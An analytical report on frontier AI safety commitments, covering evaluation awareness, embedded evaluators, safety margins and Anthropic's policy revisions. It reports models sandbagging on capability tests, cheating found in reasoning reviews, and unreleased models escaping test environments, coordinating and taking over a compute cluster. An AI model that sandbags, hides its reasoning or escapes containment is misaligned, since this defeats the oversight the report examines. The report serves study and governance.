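*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as often able to recognise an evaluation. Published rates usually measure only how often a model writes that it may be in a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put this rate at roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its experiments. Both figures are lower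 bounds on how often models recognise a test, since a model can do so without writing it down.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises findings on both sides. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar on open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a reason to check a result, but not enough to reject it.

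*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An if-then commitment should specify what happens in such cases. If the developer may treat a missing verdict as a pass, being hard to test makes a model easier to release. Under the earlier cut-off rule, the developer should fall back on its pre-test estimate of the risk.

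Sandbagging is a more direct threat to capability triggers, because the triggers themselves can motivate it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that a model could avoid restrictions by suppressing the capability that would trigger them. In an experiment reported in *Propensities Please* (2026), a model underperformed on 43 percent of ordinary data-analysis questions when a note said that high scores would count as a sign of danger, and on 96 percent after extra training designed to strengthen that incentive. The experiment does not show how often models sandbag in real evaluations.

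METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning, and the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. Both methods depend on the company's cooperation, and the review works only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

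Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends watching how scores on dangerous-capability tests change from model to model. An unexpected dip would be a reason to investigate. Small trials such as Anthropic's in virology are too noisy for this comparison, so it will be more useful for automated tests, which developers can repeat many times.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

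Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result. Until 2026 they mostly tested finished models shortly before release or reviewed documents the company gave them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators.

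On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company supplied six METR employees with equipment and office space, and gave up the right to veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors.

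| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six people with access limited to agreed areas | OpenAI can redact confidential information and must attest to what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
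| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The OpenAI arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes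 the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment based on high access to Anthropic's information, shows both the value and the limits of access. From August to October, the company gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR could then say publicly that models had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had not said in August. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself considers this arrangement less than ideal.

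A lighter review in October had the opposite problem, because it was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A company will want to redact more when an evaluator sees more, so an evaluator's right to publish without a company veto doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

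Access to documents also protects against only some kinds of gaming. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself during the August-to-October assessment. It could notice if Anthropic had interpreted its test results too favourably, but it could not find out whether a more determined tester would have got higher scores. To find that out, evaluators need the model, computing power and enough time.

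Such access creates security risks. Outside testers may need models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic warns that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce the persistent, obstacle-avoiding behaviour behind its recent incidents. Evaluators inside a company also learn trade secrets. OpenAI's principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That time can protect the public from attackers, but it also delays the warning.

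Few organisations can do these evaluations, and METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism even if it holds no shares in the company. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure but means someone else has to fund the staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, as one of its principles, a law requiring companies to admit evaluators. Such a law would make evaluators less dependent on invitations.

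Even a well-informed evaluator may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programme "may not amount to much" if findings have little effect on decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about a threshold. Evaluators can embarrass a company that ignores them if the redactions leave enough for the public to understand the disagreement.

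### Private tests, several indicators and staff reports

A test that the developer has never seen is harder to train for. Outside evaluators can write such tests and keep them private, and EvalDetectBench offers a way to check beforehand how easily models recognise them as tests. But other researchers can't inspect private questions, so flaws may go unnoticed. A test may also stop being private once a developer has run it on its own computers. Evaluators would then need a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive in biology.

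Using several indicators protects against the failure of any one of them. In the two-period example, a single test with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent has an expected loss of 10, no better than restricting everything in period two. If a developer uses three such tests with independent errors and responds when any one goes off, the tests catch 94 percent of dangerous systems and flag 27 percent of harmless ones. The expected loss falls to 5.3, despite the extra false alarms.

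Gaming tends to make the tests' errors dependent, because a model that sandbags on one test may sandbag on all three, and a team that makes little effort on one will probably do the same on the others. Three tests run by the same people may therefore add almost nothing to the evidence from one. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an automated test, an outsider's trial and records of how employees use the model. A model that performs worse on tests than in everyday work would then stand out.

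Employees are often the first to know that a test was weak or a summary misleading. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, and shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, according to Williams and Freund. Those employees can compare the public version with the full one. Anonymity offers limited protection when only a few people worked on a test, and the channel is of little use if reports go to the managers responsible for the violation. Direct contact with outside evaluators would help, but OpenAI's rule about unapproved employees hinders it.

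Employees also need to believe that they won't lose their jobs for speaking up. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't establish why the company fired them, but colleagues deciding whether to talk to an evaluator may still worry that they could be fired too. Protecting employees who speak up also creates problems for companies, since some reports will be mistaken and some will expose secrets. Letting staff report to a cleared evaluator instead of the press reduces the risk of exposing secrets.

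### Whether milder consequences weaken the rule

Karnofsky's own remedy was to make the consequences less severe. He thinks commitments work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks that seek weapons advice were one such target, but the security required at the higher thresholds was not achievable.

One objection to softening the response is that a company will admit anything if the admission has no consequences. The two-period example shows when this objection is right. Suppose that a perfect test finds danger, and that a full restriction costs 10 and prevents all the harm, while a milder safeguard costs 2 and prevents 60 percent of it. If the company always admits the danger under the milder rule, the expected loss is 8.4. The strict rule does better if the company admits the danger under it more than about 64 percent of the time, so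 softening the response is worthwhile only if the pressure to conceal is severe.

A rule can also have two steps. The milder safeguard applies as soon as anyone has good reason to suspect danger, and the full restriction follows if further tests confirm it. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this way. If the first step always happens and the second follows in time in half of the dangerous cases, the expected loss is 5.2, compared with 11 for a strict rule that has no first step and that the company triggers only half the time.

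Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, crossing that threshold mainly commits it to pursue goals on its safety roadmap. The company might have been slower to declare the crossing if it had then been required to pause. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, and companies face legal liability for misleading investors, so Anthropic may have disclosed the crossing for that reason instead.

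The second step brings back the pressure to avoid confirming the danger, because confirmation now triggers the more demanding response. The company can reasonably take the first step alone, since a false alarm does little harm. The second should depend on a test or an evaluator that the company does not control, with a deadline so that the milder safeguard doesn't become permanent by default. Anthropic's February revision instead removed the pause, which made it easier for the company to be honest about danger but gave no one outside the company the power to require a stronger response.

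## Making sure the response arrives in time

A developer can judge its test results honestly and still act too late. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023 and activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) twenty months later, in May 2025. The safeguards were ready in time for Claude Opus 4 because the company had started work on them early. If it had waited until its tests gave cause for concern, it would have had to hold the model back, perhaps for many months, or release it without the safeguards.

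### Where the time goes

The response time has five stages.

| Stage | Example of how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | Three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports |
| Testing | Days for automated tests, more than a year for the largest laboratory trial |
| Deciding | About four months for Anthropic's threshold on automated research |
| Building the safeguards | Up to twenty months for ASL-3 |
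| Taking effect | Hours for a model on the developer's own servers |

Companies also test new models before release, so the wait for a test is often shorter than the gap between reports. The four-month estimate for a decision covers the period from 15 July 2026, the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible, to Anthropic's announcement in November. The estimate is rough because the evidence in July was unclear and the announcement relied partly on forecasts.

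Building the safeguards is the hardest stage to predict. The ASL-3 safeguards took at most twenty months of work, since Anthropic was doing much else in that time, and the company says the costs were reasonable. The next level of security may be out of reach. In a report quoted by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND says its highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. A developer that makes SL5 its response can't say how long the response will take, so it has in effect promised to stop development.

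Small companies may have to stop research even to meet a less demanding security standard. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes a conversation about companies that have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. Such a company might have to halt its research and put the whole team to work on security.

The last stage takes longer when the response depends on other people. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, patching them then became the bottleneck. Fist and Khan, of the policy think tank Institute for Progress, mention a US government programme that gives 30 days' early access to new models for the same purpose. They think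 such a head start is much harder to use in biology, where there is often nothing to patch.

A slow response can cancel the benefit of a good test. In the two-period example, the trigger lost its advantage if 30 percent of the harm occurred before the response. If period two lasts two years and the harm is spread evenly over it, the developer has about seven months to respond. A five-month response raises the expected loss from 4.6 to about 8.4, and a ten-month response raises it to 12.1, which is worse than restricting everything without testing.

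### How large the safety margin has to be

A safety margin starts the clock before the danger arrives. To work, it has to cover all the progress that AI makes while the response is under way:

safety margin ≥ rate of capability growth × response time

The growth rate can come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If a response takes ten months (three waiting for a test, one testing, one deciding and five building the safeguards), the margin has to be at least 11.7 points. If models became dangerous at a score of 180, a figure invented for this example, the threshold would have to be about 168.

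However, progress is uneven. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. That release raised the record by as much as the trend would in about four months. With the danger threshold at 180, a developer that began its response when a model scored 169 would have had about nine months left on the trend, but only about five once a model scored 174.

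The margin therefore has to cover models that are better than the trend predicts. Epoch AI's trend line was at 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was almost at the top of the range. Allowing for a model that far above the trend adds about six points and brings the margin to nearly 18.

The trend can also change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth had sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A developer that had set a margin of 6.7 points, enough for ten months at the old rate, would have had only about five months at the new one.

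A model's score can also change after it is published. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure in the November newsletter, a difference of about two and a half months of growth. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points and only the distance between two models is meaningful. A developer can avoid the problem by defining its threshold as a distance from a named older model and scoring both models on the same version of the index.

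A margin in index points works less well for a single dangerous skill. Lee gives Astra a score of 170 for mathematics, four points above its overall score at the time. In cybersecurity, Claude models went from never completing TLO, the simulated network attack, to completing it more often than not in about two months. A developer that waited for the first success before starting a ten-month response would have been far too late. For skills like these, the threshold has to be a partial success, such as completing a certain number of the attack's 32 steps.

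### What a late response can and cannot undo

Developers can withdraw a model quickly if it runs only on their own servers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

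The response was fast but crude. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving its American customers. The alarm may also have been false, or at least exaggerated. It followed a warning from Amazon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Amazon had found only a narrow way around the safeguards. Because the models were on Anthropic's servers, the company could correct any mistake, and it restored access on 1 July with extra filters on some cybersecurity questions.

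Cutting off access does not undo what people have already done with a model. A user may have kept instructions or attack code that the model wrote. Competitors may have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

Publishing the weights is worse because the developer can no longer shut the model down. In the two-period example, a trigger that goes off only after publication has an expected loss of 22.6, compared with 20 for never restricting, because the restriction causes losses for the developer or government and prevents nothing. The margin also has to be larger for a published model, to cover any improvements other people might later make through further training and better tools.

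Theft of a model has the same result as publishing it, and the developer may not notice the theft. Security therefore has to be in place before the model has the dangerous capability, which may mean before training ends. Painter notes that experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state or only delay it.

A restriction on one company also loses some of its effect as others catch up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average lag of Chinese models behind the US frontier at seven months since 2023, but the lag can be shorter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the index in July 2026, about four and a half months after the first US model passed that level. If the model that catches up has no comparable safeguards, defenders have only the months of that lag to prepare.

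### Use inside the company

Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan. If a developer waits until just before release to test a model for dangerous capabilities, two months of internal use reduce the margin by 2.3 points.

Models can also cause harm during those months, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Fist and Khan describe how separate copies of OpenAI's unreleased models, each supposedly confined to its own test environment, found ways to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared flaws they had discovered in common software, broke out, and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. A response that takes months would come too late to stop an event like this. The developer needs monitoring that can stop a model while it is working, starting with its first internal use.

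The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models partly addresses this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code calls for lighter evaluations at set points, which a developer can define by training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. These tests shorten the first stage of the response because the developer doesn't have to wait for a finished model.

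### If AI speeds up AI research

The companies use these models internally mainly to build better ones. If that doubled the rate of progress, a margin of 11.7 points would last five months instead of ten. At five times the current rate, the pace named in OpenAI's threshold for automated research, it would last two months.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of a speed-up. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the gain in productivity. Higher output also does not speed up progress proportionally,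 because experiments still need computing power. In August the company estimated that the overall speed-up in its research was less than twofold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November, The News International reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

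Independent measurements haven't settled whether AI progress is speeding up. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own figures suggested a new, steeper trend with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Fable 5.2's score in November was unusually high, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

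Estimates of past progress differ too. Anthropic says the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months, while Fist and Khan use a figure of seven months. Over a ten-month response, that length would grow 5.7-fold at the faster rate and 2.7-fold at the slower one.

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research help estimate how much time remains to prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI has aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. METR, in a simple forecast cited by Fist and Khan, projects that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

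AI may speed up work on safeguards too, but it does much less to shorten the stages that depend on people, such as laboratory trials, hiring and decisions by senior staff. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI doubles the pace of progress and cuts the five months of building safeguards by three quarters, the response takes a little over six months instead of ten, but the margin needed still rises from 11.7 points to 14.6.

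Since nobody knows the future rate, a developer should review its margin whenever it has a new estimate.

### Preparing before the trigger

The most direct way to shorten the response is to build the safeguards in advance, so that only the decision to switch them on remains. In the two-year version of the example, cutting the response from ten months to five reduces the expected loss by 3.75, so preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Some of the money will be wasted if the danger never comes.

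A commitment can encourage this preparation, as Anthropic's hiring showed. Without one, Painter argues, managers tend to see model development as essential to the company and security as nice to have. With one, they can see that unfinished security could delay their next model. For small companies, he thinks making advanced security much cheaper and easier to install would help most.

Governments need legal authority and staff. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It claims that the United States could already require companies to pace frontier development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", although preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly. It describes its proposals as tentative and the product of about a week's work.

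The order against Fable 5 supports part of this claim. The government used existing export-control powers, without a new law or agency, and Anthropic complied within hours. But the order restricted access to finished models, and any customer could see that they were no longer available. Pacing would restrict training and internal research, which outsiders can't observe. The episode also doesn't show that export-control law would let the government stop an American company from training a model with American staff.

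Even the simplest proposal by Lifland and colleagues, a temporary pause, has to cover internal models, so someone must check that companies have stopped improving them. Their next option relies on auditors with extensive access inside the companies, but in late 2026 such auditors were a few small teams that the companies had invited in. Their preferred option, a limit on risk enforced by independent assessors, needs more preparation, and they warn that it may be hard to carry out competently. Their claim about setup time is therefore convincing for issuing an order, but much less convincing for checking that companies obey it.

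Fist and Khan give a different reason for the government to prepare now. They expect that a serious scare caused by automated research would put politicians under pressure to act, possibly leading them to choose a badly designed or draconian policy. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also keep computing power from useful work elsewhere. The preparations they want include more government expertise and technology for verifying what companies are doing.

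### Plans and rehearsals

China has one of the more developed plans for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They recommend making frontier safety frameworks compulsory for prevention and monitoring. They compare these frameworks to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

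Western rules focus on how quickly companies must report incidents to the government. The EU code gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. These deadlines apply once something has gone wrong, and they do not limit how long a company may take to decide that a model has crossed a threshold or to build the safeguards.

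Published accounts of a complete response rehearsal, with timings for each stage, are hard to find. A company could run one cheaply by giving its staff an invented test result and recording how long they take to decide what to do, restrict internal access and switch on the filters. The order against Fable 5 was in effect an unplanned drill for one stage. It showed that Anthropic could withdraw a model in an evening but couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in that time.

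### A different margin for each response

A developer can use different thresholds for different safeguards. The table shows the margin that four responses would need at the present rate of progress and at twice that rate. The first duration comes from the Fable 5 order, the second from the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, and the fourth from the introduction of ASL-3. These durations leave out the time spent waiting for tests and making decisions.

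| Response | Duration | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to a model on the developer's servers | One day | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Improve existing filters | Six weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Complete the ten-month response in the earlier example | Ten months | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| Build a new level of safeguards | Twenty months | 23.3 | 46.7 |

The quick responses can wait until a model is close to the danger point, which keeps false alarms low, but the slow ones have to start earlier. A margin of 23.3 points is wider than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which the index fixes at 20 points. Nobody can say with much confidence what test results to expect from a model that far below the danger point. For safeguards that take this long, it is safer to start building now and make only their use conditional.

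An early threshold can also trigger preparation without restricting anything. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. A developer would place the yellow line early enough to complete its response before a model reaches the red one.

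Under the EU code, companies must define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when their own models will exceed the highest level they have defined, so that authorities can plan. If a company expects its models to cross a level in eight months but needs ten months to prepare its response, the response will come two months late.

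## Whether companies keep the commitment when it becomes costly

A developer whose safeguards will be two months late can hold its model back, as it promised, or rewrite the promise. Holding back is harder than it seemed when the developer made the promise, because the model is now nearly finished, customers are waiting for it and rivals have something similar. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice for someone when they make it but not when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

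Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave this example in 1977. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. People expect this, so they build there despite the announcement.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 5 units of value for each month it pauses, through lost sales and falling behind rivals, and that it would lose 20 units through lost trust if it broke its promise. The company will keep its promise if the pause lasts up to four months and break it if the pause has to be longer. If a rival catches up and the monthly loss doubles, the limit falls to two months. A good record on short delays is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it had to stop for a year.

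Rewriting a policy early usually harms a company less than breaking it. The company can explain its reasons calmly, and nobody can point to a dangerous model that it released in violation of its own rules. If rewriting does 10 units of harm and breaking the policy does 20, the company will want to rewrite as soon as it foresees a pause of more than two months.

A company also decides for itself when to rewrite its commitments. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. Nobody outside this structure had to agree. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he began pushing for the 2026 rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year.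 The process did slow the change, but the people who slowed it were part of a company that would also have suffered from a pause.

Anthropic had anticipated some of this in the first version of the policy. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it described its next set of requirements as "difficult, binding constraints".

### How the escape clause grew

An escape clause is one answer to time inconsistency, because a developer does not break its promise by relaxing its rule in circumstances it named in advance. It is hard to write a clause that covers real emergencies but not ordinary competition. Anthropic broadened its clause over time.

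| Version | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards | What it promised to do then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act |
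| 3.0 (February 2026) | No clause, since the strictest safeguards are no longer promises | Delay its models only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |

In 2023 Anthropic had also written in a footnote that another company's catastrophically risky language model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose such a risk. The footnote was about how to measure a model's risk, and its stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

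The later clause relied on nearly the opposite reasoning, that if a rival is already creating the danger, the extra risk from Anthropic's own model would be small, as the company argued. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if one developer releases a dangerous model and a 12 percent chance if two do. The second developer adds only two percentage points. But the risk would have been zero if both had held back, and if each expects the other to go ahead, both can describe themselves as going second.

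Other companies had similar provisions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Anthropic adopted much the same structure a year later but attracted far more criticism because it had seemed to promise more.

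### The triggers of 2025

Three developers reached a trigger or a warning level during 2025.

| Developer and model | Evidence | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | The company could not rule out significant help to novices with weapons | Filters, access controls and stronger security (ASL-3) | None announced |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July) | No definitive proof that the model could help novices cause severe biological harm | Its safeguards for "High" biological capability | None announced |
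| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Results reached alert levels, set below the actual thresholds, for cyberattacks and for weapons respectively | More testing and faster work on safeguards | None announced |

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. It came out a few weeks before GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without proof that their models had reached the threshold, although they could easily have defended waiting.

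Anthropic had written this standard into its policy. Under version 2.2, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. If the safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training models of equal or greater ability until its security met the required standard. Anthropic did not have to use the harsher steps, because its safeguards were ready.

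There is good evidence that the promise changed what Anthropic did. The company credits it with pushing staff to develop better classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who advised on the work, says a public commitment helped because the tasks fell to busy teams with other priorities. These teams had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and make sure that partners selling the model used them too. He thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

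The security half of the response is a less clear success. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The new version no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that a novice was more likely to misuse the model through a jailbreak than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This is a reasonable account of the threat, but Karnofsky reports that some people at Anthropic had believed they were aiming for protection against even sophisticated insiders, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic met its standard partly by building safeguards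 and partly by adopting an easier interpretation of what those safeguards had to do.

Anthropic had relaxed a smaller rule in the same way. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its new policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months. The company said the short deadline had led to rushed testing and the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have learned of them otherwise.

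### The promise to define the next level

In its first policy, Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 almost undefined, since it did not yet know what more capable models would require. It promised to define the ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests for them, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Without this promise, the company could have gone on to develop models that its written rules did not cover.

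Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3. The company explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the rule would have added "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic described the March changes as minor and mentioned the new promise, but not the one it replaced.

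Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on whether one thinks it had promised to define the dangerous capabilities for ASL-4 or the safeguards. The March update added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and divided automated AI research into two levels. So Anthropic had described the next set of dangerous capabilities before it activated ASL-3, but not the safeguards. Version 2.2 only included a plan to add more information about the ASL-4 standards for weapons, and the company never clearly defined them.

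The missing half mattered because people had used the promise to defend the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic who thought the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He argued, among other things, that Anthropic had committed to write, by the time it reached ASL-3, the conditions that would halt scaling beyond that level. A reader who accepted this in 2023 would have expected a specific list of requirements by May 2025.

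### What changed on 24 February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic removed that description and divided the requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and plans that it would follow regardless of what its rivals did.

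| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help to novices | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Weapons help to stronger groups | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | ASL-3 safeguards over a wider range of uses; stronger ones recommended to the industry |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Security against theft by states, at a minimum | Research projects on such security; the security itself recommended to the industry |
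| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Public reporting | Summaries when a model is released | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets.

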